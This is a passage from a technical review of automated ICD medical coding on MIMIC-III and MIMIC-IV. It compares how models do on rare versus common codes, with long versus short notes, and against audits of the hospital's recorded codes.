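Researchers group codes of similar frequency to get around this. *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, a 2023 replication, found that all six models performed poorly on rare codes. According to Motzfeldt and colleagues, it also found that a code's F1 rises with the logarithm of its frequency until the code has roughly 100 training examples, then levels off. Going from 5 examples to 10 therefore raises F1 as much as going from 50 to 100.

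Cheng and colleagues give the most detailed recent breakdown for MIMIC-III. The table shows micro F1 within each frequency band, in percent. PLM-CA is a close relative of PLM-ICD that uses no outside information about the codes. MSMN is Yuan and colleagues' synonym model, and GKI-ICD is the model from *A General Knowledge Injection Framework for ICD Coding*.

| Training examples per code | Number of codes | PLM-CA | MSMN | GKI-ICD | CoLa-ICD |
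|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 283 | 68.4 | 65.8 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| 101–500 | 737 | 50.8 | 46.1 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| 51–100 | 513 | 41.3 | 33.2 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| 11–50 | 1,823 | 29.3 | 22.7 | 32.2 | 33.8 |
| 1–10 | 5,336 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 13.2 | 19.4 |

CoLa-ICD's 19.4% on the rarest codes is much higher than PLM-CA's 2.9% but still very low. If the model predicted these codes about as often as the coders recorded them, it would find one case in five, and four in five of its predictions would be wrong.

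These scores keep rising past 100 examples, with CoLa-ICD gaining another 18 points between the 101–500 band and the top one. The two analyses may differ because the bands pool all decisions, so a few very common codes such as hypertension strongly affect the top band, whereas the 2023 analysis scored each code separately.

However, F1 was also lower for less frequent codes in a test that included only common codes and averaged their individual scores. *ShifaMind* (2026) divides the 50 most frequent ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV into three groups by frequency. PLM-ICD's macro F1 was 69.9% on the 16 most frequent codes, 65.8% on the next 16 and 60.0% on the other 18. GKI-ICD's scores were almost identical. A lack of training examples is unlikely to explain the decline, because even the rarest of the 50 codes applies to 9,435 stays.

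Part of the decline in F1 would occur even if the model distinguished notes with and without a code equally well for rare and common codes. Suppose a model finds 80% of the notes with a code and wrongly flags 5% of the notes without it. If the code applies to 40% of notes, precision is 0.91 and F1 is 0.85. If it applies to 4%, precision is 0.40 and F1 is 0.53. A drop in F1 between bands therefore overstates how much worse the model has learned the rarer codes, although someone checking its predictions would still have to reject more false alarms.

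Language models that generate codes also score much lower on rare ones. In *Beyond ICD Codes*, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 60.8% on MIMIC-IV's ICD-10 codes with more than 500 training examples but only 3.5% on those with one to ten. Replacing the codes with semantic identifiers raised these scores to 63.2% and 4.2%. The largest gain, 4.1 points, was on codes with 101 to 500 examples. CoLa-ICD scored 65.9% and 20.4% in the corresponding bands of its own MIMIC-IV test. The two studies prepared the data differently, with 11,279 codes in the rarest band in one and 19,532 in the other, but this probably can't account for a 16-point gap on rare codes.

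### Common codes that are hard and rare codes that are easy

Code frequency affects scores but doesn't fully determine them. The four models in the table had the same examples of the rarest codes, yet their scores on those codes range from 2.9% to 19.4%. Even on codes with hundreds of examples each, the best model scores only 69.3%.

Some common conditions are hard to code because of how doctors write about them. Motzfeldt and colleagues built a system of language-model agents that finds codes by looking up phrases from the note in the ICD-10 alphabetical index. The system had no training on the hospital's codes, so their frequency can't explain its errors. It was good at finding the index entries for respiratory and genitourinary diseases, but it often missed evidence for mental disorders, eye conditions, and codes that describe a patient's history or circumstances. The missed phrases included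 "quit smoking", "depression", the drug name "warfarin" and "Hx of CVA" (a history of stroke).

The 50 most frequent ICD-9 codes in MIMIC-III include those for depression, past tobacco use and long-term use of anticoagulants such as warfarin. A model trained on thousands of examples can learn the phrases that indicate these codes, but it still has to tell a past condition from a present one, or infer a code from a drug mentioned in the summary.

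A rare code can be easy to assign if the evidence is distinctive. Cheng and colleagues show a note containing the phrase "actual drinking of bleach", which CoLa-ICD linked to code 983.9 (toxic effect of an unspecified caustic substance). GKI-ICD missed the code. They chose this case to illustrate their model's strengths, so it shows only that such successes are possible. A rare code that differs from a common one by a single detail, such as the side of the body or the stage of a disease, is likely to be much harder.

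### When the two tests rank models differently

Developers often test new designs only on common codes. Gan and colleagues looked at 25 studies, but did not claim that the list was complete. Eleven of the studies reported no results on the full set of codes. Another four did, but used their results on the 50 most common codes to emphasise their contribution.

In the 2018 results, the plain convolutional network narrowly beat CAML on the top-50 test but lost to it by 12 points of micro F1 on the full-code test. A developer who had seen only the top-50 scores might have abandoned CAML's label-wise attention.

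As the replications found, tuning both models put CAML ahead on the top-50 test too, and a larger training set nearly closed the gap. The reversal therefore came at least partly from poor settings and too few notes. But other reversals appear in the 2023 replication, which tuned its models. Gan and colleagues list the order of the six models by macro AUC-ROC, here from worst to best:

- **Top-50 test:** Bi-GRU, CAML, plain convolutional network, MultiResCNN, LAAT, PLM-ICD.
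- **Full-code test:** plain convolutional network, Bi-GRU, CAML, LAAT, MultiResCNN, PLM-ICD.

Gan and colleagues call the correlation between the two rankings low, but that seems to understate it for these six models. The two tests put 12 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order, and the rank correlation is 0.77. Two of the three disagreements involve the plain network, and the third is between LAAT and MultiResCNN, which score similarly in most comparisons. The top-50 test can probably identify a much better model, but it is a poor way to choose between similar ones.

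Generative models give more reason for caution about top-50 rankings, which can depend on the size and training of the particular model as much as on the general approach. Wang and colleagues' Qwen model beat PLM-ICD on the 50 most frequent codes but lost to it on the full set. Motzfeldt and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 7,500 notes. On the top 50 codes, its micro F1 was 40% when it wrote out the codes, compared with 71% for PLM-ICD. It also reached 71% when they replaced its text output with label-wise attention.

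### Adding knowledge about the codes

The most successful remedies so far give the model information about what a code means. In CAML, each code has its own output vector, which the model can learn only from notes with that code. *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings* replaces it with a formula of the form

p(c) = σ( r(c) · W v(c) ),

where r(c) summarises the text for code c, v(c) is the average of the vectors for the code's synonyms, and all codes share the learned matrix W. Every code's examples help to train W, so a rare code can benefit from what the model learned about common ones.

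Cheng and colleagues' breakdown suggests that synonyms help mainly with the rarest codes. MSMN scores 7.0% on these codes, compared with 2.9% for PLM-CA, but it scores 2.6 to 8.1 points lower than PLM-CA in every other frequency band, probably because its text encoder is older. When Cheng and colleagues removed both the synonyms and the generated terms from CoLa-ICD, its score on the rarest codes fell from 19.4% to 15.3%.

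CoLa-ICD also has an extra training objective that compares the evidence for a code with that code's own terms. If f is the vector for the evidence and p the vector for the correct code, the penalty is

−log [ exp(sim(f, p)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(f, pⱼ)/τ) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity, τ is 0.1, and the sum runs over the note's recorded codes and 128 wrong ones. The method deliberately picks 30% of the wrong codes for their similarity to the evidence. If the similarity is 0.8 for the right code and 0.7 for a single close rival, the fraction is 0.73 and the penalty 0.31. Pushing the rival down to 0.5 would reduce the penalty to 0.05. This gives the model a direct reason to learn fine distinctions, which the ordinary objective barely rewards for rare codes. Without it, the score on the rarest codes was 16.7%.

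Simpler uses of the same knowledge have failed. Chen and colleagues reran several older models and scored them on codes with two to ten training examples:

| Model | Micro AUC-ROC | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CAML | 50.0 | 0.00 |
| CAML with code descriptions | 50.0 | 0.00 |
| MultiResCNN | 81.7 | 0.65 |
| JointLAAT | 87.2 | 0.79 |
| LAAT | 88.8 | 3.23 |
| TransICD | 79.9 | 5.54 |
| Chen and colleagues' model | 94.5 | 6.72 |
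| The same, with extra training notes made by shuffling sentences | 94.5 | 7.15 |

JointLAAT, which predicts a code's category first, did worse on these codes than plain LAAT because it tends to miss the code when it misses the category. Its published gain in macro F1 over LAAT therefore probably came from codes with more examples. CAML's AUC-ROC of exactly 50% means it ranked codes no better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with its published macro AUC-ROC of 89.5% over all codes, so something may have gone wrong in the rerun.

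Chen and colleagues' own model represents each code at three levels: the code itself, codes for similar organs, and codes for the same body system. At each level it links codes that tend to occur together. The model can then apply the general association between wounds and anaemia from blood loss, which has many more examples, to a rare wound code such as 879.5. Its micro F1 on rare codes was 6.72%, compared with 4.23% for a version that used ordinary label-wise attention. Including code counts from the test set and MIMIC-IV raised the model's score to 7.35%, but that isn't a fair test score because the counts contain information about the answers.

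In CoLa-ICD, the links between codes add 2.0 points on the rarest codes, less than the synonyms do. The formula for link strength may limit this benefit, because it gives the highest possible value, log 47,724 or 10.8, to two codes that each occur once in the training set, in the same stay. Many of the ten links that CoLa-ICD keeps for a rare code could therefore be coincidences. *Enhancing Rare Codes via Probability-Biased Directed Graph Attention for Long-Tail ICD Coding* criticises earlier methods for treating a link as simply present or absent. It argues for conditional probabilities, which can express that a rare complication almost always occurs with a common disease, even though the disease usually occurs without it.

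### Adding training notes

Another approach is to generate notes for rare codes, as Vo, Wu and Ding (2025) did in *Synthetic Clinical Notes for Rare ICD Codes*, producing about 90,000 summaries covering 7,902 codes. For a code with one to nine training examples, they copied the full list of codes from a real hospital stay that included it, so that the combination would be realistic. For a code with no examples, they took the list from a real stay with a closely related code and replaced that code with the missing one. A language model then wrote a summary from the list, using code descriptions, synonyms and excerpts from similar real notes.

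Further training on these notes raised GKI-ICD's macro F1 from 12.3% to 13.2% and PLM-ICD's from 10.4% to 11.1%. Micro F1 rose by 0.7 and 0.4 points. Across 8,929 codes, GKI-ICD's gain in macro F1 is equivalent to raising about 80 codes from an F1 of 0 to 1. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that this is a small gain for 90,000 notes. Some of it may come from training for longer rather than from the added notes, since they don't report a model that trained for longer on real notes alone.

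An earlier attempt, *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?*, used 9,606 invented notes based only on descriptions of rare ICD-10 codes. According to Vo and colleagues, this improved macro F1 modestly and reduced errors outside the correct code family, but slightly lowered micro F1. Clinicians who reviewed the notes found that the key concepts were accurate but the writing had little variety or context. A model trained on such notes may recognise a disease by its textbook name but miss it when a doctor uses shorthand.

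Real notes coded under a different ICD version are a more promising source of training data. Liu and Nguyen tested this by adding the ICD-9 notes from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV to the ICD-10 training set of DualLAAT, a model that represents codes by their descriptions. On about 18,000 ICD-10 codes that occur fewer than ten times in the data, micro F1 rose from 8.4% to 10.7%, and mean average precision from 19.5% to 21.4%.

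Only 24.3% of ICD-9 codes have an exact match in ICD-10, so much of the gain may come from related codes with similar descriptions. Duplicate stays can't explain the gain, since Liu and Nguyen found only one patient in the ICD-10 test set who also had ICD-9 stays. The gain on rare ICD-9 codes was larger, from 7.2% to 10.9%, but the training and test sets for that result may share stays. One duplicate could noticeably change the score for a code with fewer than ten cases.

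The relative improvement on ICD-10 codes is 27%, but 10.7% is still too low for unsupervised use. That figure is not directly comparable with CoLa-ICD's 20.4%, because Liu and Nguyen define rare codes by their frequency in the whole dataset, so some may have no training examples. A hospital with old ICD-9 records could still use them in this way at little cost. Larger collections of real notes exist outside Boston. *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives* (Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues, 2026) used one from a cohort of 1.8 million patients.

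### Looking codes up

Human coders can assign a code they have never seen before by looking it up. Motzfeldt and colleagues' agents work similarly. They pick out relevant phrases, search the alphabetical index, check the candidate codes against the coding guidelines, and then settle conflicts between codes.

The test used MIMIC-III notes that human annotators had recoded in ICD-10, with about 1,000 possible codes. The best version scored higher than PLM-ICD on macro F1 (28% against 25%) but lower on micro F1 (43% against 48%). PLM-ICD was trained on the same hospital's records, which gave it an advantage on common codes, though many of those records contain codes that the notes don't support.

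When a smaller version of the system could choose from all 70,000 or so ICD-10 codes, its macro F1 fell from 24% to 14% and its micro F1 from 38% to 32%. A longer list contains more plausible wrong answers, so being able to look up any code is not enough. Motzfeldt and colleagues recommend using such systems to assist human coders, not replace them. They used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may well do better at choosing between similar codes.

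## Results by note length

Note length affects current models much less than early work suggested. Cutting each note to its first 512 words lowers a good model's micro F1 by about ten points, but extending the input beyond 2,500 words raises it by a point at most. The first transformer models did badly on long notes partly because they processed too little of the text and partly because of how they combined what they processed.

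### How long the notes are

Published lengths for MIMIC-III discharge summaries differ because researchers count different units. *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* gives a median of 1,388, presumably in words, with a minimum of 105 and a maximum of 7,567. Pascual, Luck and Wattenhofer (2021), in *Towards BERT-based Automatic ICD Coding*, count tokens and get a median of 2,500 and a maximum of 18,429. Language models split some medical terms into several tokens, which explains part of the difference. Huang and colleagues measured 1.60 tokens per word with BERT's general vocabulary and 1.35 with one built from biomedical text.

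BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, about a fifth of the median note length reported by Pascual and colleagues. The limit exists because a transformer compares every token with every other token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A 2,500-token note needs about 24 times as many comparisons as a 512-token extract.

Researchers expected this limit to hurt performance a lot because the evidence for a code may be a few words anywhere in the note. In the invented pneumonia summary, the first two sentences support the codes for pneumonia, hypertension and diabetes. A model that stopped there would have no evidence of the respiratory failure, the intubation or the ventilator.

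### Scores at different lengths

The most informative experiments use the same notes and codes and change only how much text the model reads. Afkanpour, Adeel and colleagues did this with a small BERT model in *BERT for Long Documents* (2022). Like PLM-ICD, the model reads the note in segments, here of 512 tokens, and applies label-wise attention to all of them together. Its scores rose steadily as they raised the limit on note length from 512 to 8,192 tokens. At 4,096 tokens and above, it scored higher than their retrained CAML (54.7%).

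The table shows this and similar experiments on the full-code test.

| Model | Text read | Micro F1 | Notes scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAAT | First 512 words | 47.3 | Test |
| LAAT | First 4,000 words | 57.5 | Test |
| Standard BERT | First 512 tokens | 38.9 | Test |
| Standard BERT | Longer text, in segments | 40.9 | Test |
| Afkanpour and colleagues' BERT | First 512 tokens | 41.5 | Test |
| Afkanpour and colleagues' BERT | First 8,192 tokens | 56.8 | Test |
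| PLM-ICD | First 3,072 tokens | 59.6 | Validation |
| PLM-ICD | First 6,144 tokens | 60.0 | Validation |
| MultiResCNN | First 2,500 to 6,500 tokens | 55.7–56.6 | Validation |

Nearly all the gains from raising the input limit come at low limits. Doubling PLM-ICD's limit from 3,072 to 6,144 tokens added 0.4 points, which is close to its normal variation between training runs. Li and Yu tried five limits for MultiResCNN, the highest longer than any note in the validation set, and found no significant differences. *Automated ICD Coding using Extreme Multi-label Long Text Transformer-based Models* (2022) got its best result from a tuned PLM-ICD at 5,120 tokens, so there may be a small benefit to exceeding the 3,072 tokens that Huang and colleagues chose to save computation.

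Similarly, the 2023 replication, *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, concludes that long documents have only a negligible impact. According to Gan and colleagues, the replication found little difference between cutting notes at 4,000 words and at 2,500.

### Why early BERT models lost to convolutional networks

The 512-token limit was probably not BERT's main problem. In Huang and colleagues' test, letting BERT read more of the note added only 2.0 points, and it still scored well below a LAAT model that read just the first 512 words.

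The larger problem was that standard BERT makes a single vector for each segment. Huang and colleagues averaged these vectors over the note, so a short phrase had little influence on the result. Extra text is of little use without label-wise attention to pick out the evidence, which explains why Afkanpour and colleagues' model gained 15 points from longer input and standard BERT gained two.

Their model was also small, with 14 million parameters and no medical pretraining. It still scored almost 10 points higher than the best BERT model in *Does the magic of BERT apply to medical code assignment*, a 2021 comparison of seven pretrained models. That BERT model scored only 47.0%, although it had medical pretraining and read up to 2,500 tokens. Afkanpour and colleagues point to its use of one vector per segment as a key difference.

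In the 2021 comparison, BERT models also scored higher on the top-50 test when they read up to 2,500 tokens of each note instead of 512. Micro F1 rose by 5.6 to 10.5 points for six of the seven models. The seventh gained 28.5 points, but its score on the shorter text was so low (36.6%) that its training had probably gone wrong. The longer versions also had an extra transformer to combine the segments of each note, so the additional text may not account for the whole gain.

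BERT had mixed results against convolutional networks. On the full-code test, its 47.0% was above the plain network's published 41.9% but below CAML's 53.9%. On the top-50 test, the BERT model with the highest F1 had a higher micro F1 than the retrained plain network (68.1% against 67.1%) but a lower micro AUC-ROC (90.8% against 93.1%).

Training on separate pieces of a note caused a different failure. Pascual and colleagues split each summary into 512-token pieces and trained a medical BERT model to predict all of the stay's top-50 codes from one piece at a time. Most pieces probably contain evidence for only some of those codes, so many training labels had no support in the text. The model failed to learn, and a second network that combined the pieces had a macro AUC-ROC of 50.5%, about the same as guessing. Pascual and colleagues blame the mixing of pieces from different parts of the notes.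 Their learning rate, ten times PLM-ICD's, may have worsened the result.

Training on the first 512 tokens of every note gave a macro AUC-ROC of about 82.4%. Using the last 512 tokens instead lowered the score by more than three points. Combining the start and end of the note raised the score to 84.4%, still well below LAAT's published 92.1%.

PLM-ICD avoids the problem by joining its segments before it predicts codes. With 24 segments of 128 tokens, it also needs only a twenty-fourth of the comparisons that a transformer would need to read all 3,072 tokens at once. Huang and colleagues compared it with Longformer, a transformer that handles long inputs by comparing most tokens only with their neighbours. Longformer scored 51.6%, against 59.8% for PLM-ICD. Much of that gap may come from medical pretraining, which raised PLM-ICD's score by 5.6 points. Afkanpour and colleagues note that few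 pretrained versions of such long-input models are available.

### Why moderate cutting costs so little

A 512-word limit removes 63% of a median-length note, while a 2,500-word limit shortens only the longest notes. In MIMIC-IV, for example, three-quarters of the summaries have at most 2,104 words (Douglas, Gan and colleagues, 2025, *Less is More*).

Even when truncating a note removes evidence for a code, the same evidence may appear earlier in the note. For *MDACE* (2023), professional coders marked the text that supports each code in a set of MIMIC-III notes. Often one coder found evidence that another had not marked, and both then agreed that it counted. A condition might appear in the history, the account of the stay and the list of diagnoses, and a model needs only one of these mentions to assign the code.

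Most of the evidence for a code also lies within a short stretch of text. When Huang and colleagues cut PLM-ICD's segments from 128 tokens to 32, which left its language model only a sentence or two of context at a time, micro F1 fell by just 1.8 points. Macro F1 fell more in relative terms, from 9.2% to 6.9%, which suggests that rarer codes depend more on the surrounding text.

Douglas and colleagues tested how much of a note is needed for coding. They trained one model to pick out disorders, abnormal findings, procedures, medications and relevant background, and another to recognise which of these were negated or only hypothetical. Removing everything else except section headings cut the median note from 1,627 words to 353. They then trained PLM-CA on the short and the full notes, using the ICD-10 stays in MIMIC-IV. Micro F1 was 58.8% and macro F1 24.8% on the short notes, compared with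 59.6% and 26.1% on the full ones. Training took 10.9 hours on the short notes and 28.8 on the full ones.

Most of the text in a long note is not needed to assign its codes. Keeping a well-chosen 22% of the text lowered the score by less than a point, whereas keeping only the first 512 tokens lowered the score of Afkanpour and colleagues' model by 15 points. The models and data differ, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

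### Longer notes and sicker patients

These results don't prove that long notes are as easy to code as short ones. Patients with complicated stays tend to have longer notes and more codes, so a correlation between note length and score could come from the length or from the number of codes. Coders' errors may also vary with note length, since Searle and colleagues found more possible omissions where the diagnosis list was longer.

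The number of codes affects some scores even if the model handles every note equally well. The hypothetical model described earlier, with a 95% chance of getting each recorded code right, would get 66% of stays with eight codes completely right, but only 29% of stays with 24 codes. Precision at 8 tends to rise with the number of codes, because a stay with 24 codes has more correct answers to fill the same eight places. A model could therefore get fewer long notes completely right and still have higher precision at 8 on them.

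The cutting experiments by Huang and colleagues, Afkanpour and colleagues, and Li and Yu control for this because they compare scores on the same notes with the same recorded codes. The replication's comparison of 2,500 and 4,000 words does too. These experiments show how extra text affects scores, but not whether a 4,000-word note is harder to code than a 1,000-word one. Answering that would require comparing long and short notes with similar numbers of codes and similar code frequencies.

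### Adding the other notes of the stay

The discharge summary is only a small part of the record. Ng, Santos and Rei (2023), in *Modelling Temporal Document Sequences for Clinical ICD Coding*, counted an average of 33 documents and 10,442 words per stay in the top-50 data. Discharge summaries and their addenda made up an average of 1,896 of those words. The tenth of stays with the most text had more than 20,000 words each.

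Ng and colleagues built a model that reads up to 32 chunks of 512 tokens from these documents. It adds information about each chunk's position, time and note type. A second transformer then relates the chunks to one another before label-wise attention. They trained one version on summaries alone and another on all notes, using the same stays and codes, and averaged five runs of each.

| Top-50 test | Summaries only | All notes |
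|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 | 72.6 | 73.3 |
| Macro F1 | 66.6 | 67.9 |
| Precision at 5 | 67.4 | 68.2 |

All three gains are statistically significant, but they are small given more than five times as much text. With an average of 5.7 top-50 codes per stay, a gain of 0.7 points in micro F1 means roughly one more correct code in every 25 stays, if the model predicts as many codes as the coders recorded. Training also took about three times as long.

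About 45% of stays had more than 32 chunks, so Ng and colleagues had to choose which to keep. On the validation set, keeping the latest chunks gave a micro F1 of 73.8%, while keeping the earliest gave 68.4%. The discharge summary comes at the end of the stay, so keeping the earliest chunks of a long record usually leaves it out. Once the model had the summary, it made little difference whether radiology, nursing or physician notes came next. The best result, 74.0%, came from taking the latest note of each type in turn. With a limit of 16 chunks, the score was 73.0%, slightly below the 73.2% from summaries alone, so the other notes helped only when the model could read many of them.

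The gain may be small because summaries already contain most of the evidence for common codes, or because the model failed to find evidence in the longer text. Ng and colleagues also doubt that coders thoroughly read more than 10,000 words for each patient. If coders missed a condition documented in a nursing note, a model that finds it gets a false positive, so the benchmark may understate the value of the full record.

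The top-50 test is also poorly suited to detecting missing evidence. A summary is likely to mention hypertension or heart failure but may omit a minor complication, such as the invented patient's urinary tract infection. Ng and colleagues expect other notes to help on the full-code test too, but they lacked the computing power to try it.

In 2026, Ghaffari and colleagues analysed GPT-5's errors and found that some recorded codes, including ones for a patient's history or current status, seemed recoverable only from parts of the record outside the discharge summary. They call this an "apparent single-document information ceiling", but caution that when GPT-5 misses a code, the summary may still contain enough evidence to infer it, or the recorded code may be wrong. They recommend giving models access to the whole record. They also want researchers to separate two tasks that the benchmark combines: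 finding the codes that a note supports and reconstructing the hospital's bill.

Notes other than the discharge summary matter most before discharge, when no summary exists. *Towards Real Time ICD Coding*, a project at Imperial College London, predicts codes from the notes available partway through a stay. It reports significant improvements from letting the model use the complete sequence of notes rather than a selection.

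Most researchers still give their models only the summary. *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding*, from July 2026, cuts it off at 2,500 tokens, as Mullenbach and colleagues did in 2018. Yet the notes for an average stay come to about 22,000 tokens, which current large language models can process at once. None of the MIMIC-III studies discussed here has compared such a model's results on the full-code test with and without the rest of the record. That comparison would help show how many of the codes models now miss are absent from the summary.

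## Audits of the recorded codes

The benchmark treats every recorded code as correct, so a model that doesn't reproduce a coder's mistake is marked wrong. Several teams have checked samples of the codes, and each found signs of errors. In one check, professional coders reviewed 302 hospital stays and confirmed only 45% of the recorded codes, although missing documents explain part of the disagreement. The implications for a model's score depend on why the auditors and the hospital's coders disagreed.

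### Four kinds of fault

| Fault | Example | Result for a model that reads the summary perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Under-coding | The summary supports a code for diabetes, but the coder left it out | False alarm |
| Unsupported code | The coder recorded a urinary tract infection that no document mentions | Miss |
| Code supported elsewhere | A progress note documents the infection, but the summary doesn't mention it | Miss |
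| Disputed choice | Two trained coders would choose different codes for the same constipation | Often a miss and a false alarm |

Under-coding and unsupported codes are coders' mistakes. A code supported elsewhere in the patient's record is correct, and the problem is that the benchmark gives the model only the discharge summary. When coders disagree about which code to use, both may be right.

The evidence for a procedure code may lie outside the discharge summary. According to *MDACE*, coders may take a procedure code only from a procedure note or operative note, but models in the benchmark are given only the summary. They can often still predict the code, because summaries usually mention the main operations, and CAML scored higher on procedures than on diagnoses.

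MIMIC-IV has the same problem. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) points out that the hospital's coders used the full chart, including documents the database team has not released. An auditor who reads every released document therefore can't always tell whether a code is unsupported or has its support in an unreleased one.

Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, give the example of an outpatient note for which two coders chose entirely different ICD-10 codes. For the patient's main complaint, one chose K59.00 (unspecified constipation) and the other chose K59.09 (other constipation). One of them also recorded that the patient had not had a COVID-19 vaccination, while the other recorded quadriplegia. A professional auditor judged all four codes defensible.

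### Searching the diagnosis lists for missing codes

Auditing every stay by hand would be expensive. Searle and colleagues estimated in 2020 that two coders, each re-coding all 52,726 stays, would need about 115 weeks and $316,000, at five minutes and $3 per document. The five-minute figure looks optimistic. In *Read, Attend, and Code* (2021), which introduced the RAC model, Kim and Ganapathi put a typical inpatient coder's speed at 2.5 charts an hour. At that rate, each coder would need more than ten years.

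Searle and colleagues audited the codes with their software tool, MedCAT, which matches phrases to medical concepts in the UMLS database and then to ICD-9 codes. It combines a dictionary with a small neural network for ambiguous phrases. They ran it only on the list of discharge diagnoses, which they found using simple rules in 92% of the summaries. They also limited it to the 400 most frequent codes, which make up 76% of all code assignments.

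To improve the tool, they first checked ten cases for each of the 400 codes in which it had failed to suggest the recorded code. Only 864 of the 4,000 cases had a usable phrase in the diagnosis list. In the other 78%, the evidence was somewhere else or the coder had made a mistake. They added the new phrases to the tool and ran it again.

A qualified clinical coder and a doctoral student with no coding experience then reviewed up to ten suggestions per code. They judged 95.5% of the sampled suggestions correct where the hospital had recorded the same code, and 87.9% correct where it had not. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 for the first group and 0.80 for the second (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Searle and colleagues dropped the codes that failed this review.

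For the ten most frequently recorded codes, potentially missing occurrences ranged from 0 to 35% of the recorded number. Hypertension (401.9) had 3,312 potentially missing occurrences, or 16%. Sepsis, chronic kidney disease and anaemia were also among the conditions that most often appeared in a diagnosis list without the matching code.

Stays with longer diagnosis lists had more potentially missing codes (correlation 0.50), but list length was only weakly correlated with the number of recorded codes (0.17). Searle and colleagues suggest that coders, who work to daily quotas, miss more codes in complicated cases. That is plausible, but a longer list also gives the tool more phrases to match, so it would suggest more codes even if coders were equally careful with every stay.

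### What the 35% does and does not measure

The percentages are relative to the number of recorded occurrences. If a code has 35 missing occurrences for every 100 recorded ones, coders left out 35 of 135 true cases, or 26%.

The tool also read only one part of each summary, so it could not detect a condition that appears only in the medical history. It matched 25% to 39% of the recorded cases of the three most common codes, which include hypertension. That implies roughly 5,000 to 8,000 matched cases of hypertension, compared with 3,312 unrecorded ones. So when the diagnosis list named hypertension, coders seem to have left out its code, 401.9, about 30% to 40% of the time, much more often than the headline figure of 16%.

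Some of those omissions were probably correct, because a mentioned condition does not always get its own code. Under American guidelines, for instance, coders use a single code from category 403 for a patient with both hypertension and chronic kidney disease. If both appear in the diagnosis list, the tool may suggest 401.9 even though the coder was right to leave it out. Searle and colleagues suspect a similar problem with 038.9, unspecified septicaemia. The list may include only "sepsis", while the organism appears elsewhere in the note and justifies a more specific code.

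Discharge summaries can mention many more conditions than are relevant to the bill. DeYoung and colleagues re-annotated 236 MIMIC-III summaries and found that each mentioned conditions corresponding to an average of 37 distinct codes. The annotators could mark at most 12 of these per summary as relevant to the bill. In one case, a boy had accidentally overdosed on an allergy drug. The poisoning was the primary code, and his seizures and habit of eating non-food items were secondary codes. The annotators marked his nausea, vomiting and lethargy as irrelevant for billing.

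Diagnosis lists are much more selective than whole summaries, so far fewer of the suggestions from Searle and colleagues' tool should be irrelevant. But their reviewers marked individual terms as correct or incorrect, which may not show whether the code belonged on the bill given the rest of the stay. About ten checks per code are also too few to establish the error rate for any one code. If nine out of ten suggestions were correct, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%.

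The audit is good evidence that coders left out some common diagnoses. It doesn't give a reliable rate of omission for the whole benchmark, and the true rate for a given code could be higher or lower than the published one.

### How missing codes change a score

Suppose the hospital recorded a code for 100 stays and it rightly applies to 35 more. A model that reads every summary perfectly predicts the code for all 135. Its recall is 1.0, its precision is 100/135, or 0.74, and its F1 is 200/235, or 0.85. In general, if there are u missing cases for each recorded one, the perfect reader's scores are

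precision = 1 / (1 + u) and F1 = 2 / (2 + u).

Codes with no support in the summary lower recall as well. The table combines the two effects for a code with 100 recorded cases.

| Recorded cases with support in the summary | Valid cases left unrecorded | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 16 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 35 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
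| 80 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The codes recorded for the training notes have the same omissions, and their effect on a model depends on whether they follow a pattern. A well-trained model assigns a code a probability close to the rate at which coders recorded it for similar notes. If coders left out hypertension at random in 35 of every 135 cases, the model would give the code a probability of about 0.74 when a note clearly states the diagnosis. The model would still predict the code, because 0.74 is above the usual decision thresholds.

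But suppose that when patients with hypertension also had ten diagnoses that were more serious, coders recorded the hypertension only 20% of the time. The model would learn to give the hypertension code a probability of 0.2 for such notes, which is below the threshold of about 0.28 that suits a model with a micro F1 of 0.56. It would therefore leave the code out, even though the summary supports it.

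Because the test set comes from the same hospital, a model that had learned this omission from the coders would score higher than one that coded the condition correctly. A hospital that bought the model to make its coding more complete would get the same gaps as before, mostly in the records of its sickest patients, and the benchmark score would not reveal them. A Danish team checked uncoded cases in its own data against the notes. Doing the same with a sample of the model's false positives would reveal some omissions, but not those the model has learned to copy.

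### Professional coders go through 302 stays again

MDACE provides a more direct comparison because professional coders worked from the notes themselves. Two inpatient coders re-coded 302 stays from the 2018 test set over two months. They worked in ICD-10, which they knew better, and software converted their codes to ICD-9. They could use 604 documents, including physicians' notes and radiology reports, and marked 3,934 passages as evidence for their codes. Other researchers use these passages to test models' explanations.

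The annotators could also see the codes that the hospital had recorded. They first coded each stay from scratch, then looked again for evidence of any recorded code they had not assigned. This second look should have made their agreement with the recorded codes higher than in a blind test.

| Codes for the 302 stays | Number |
|---|---|
| Recorded by the hospital | 5,250 |
| Assigned by the MDACE coders | 3,414 |
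| On both lists | 2,370 |
| Recorded by the hospital only | 2,880 |
| Assigned by the MDACE coders only | 1,044 |

The MDACE coders assigned an average of 11.3 codes per stay, compared with the 17.4 the hospital had recorded. They confirmed 45% of the recorded codes, and 31% of the codes they assigned were not on the hospital's list.

Missing documents account for part of the difference. More than 37% of the stays had no operative note, so the coders could not assign the procedure codes. These make up 33% of the recorded codes that the coders failed to confirm, or about 950. Excluding them leaves roughly 1,930 unconfirmed codes.

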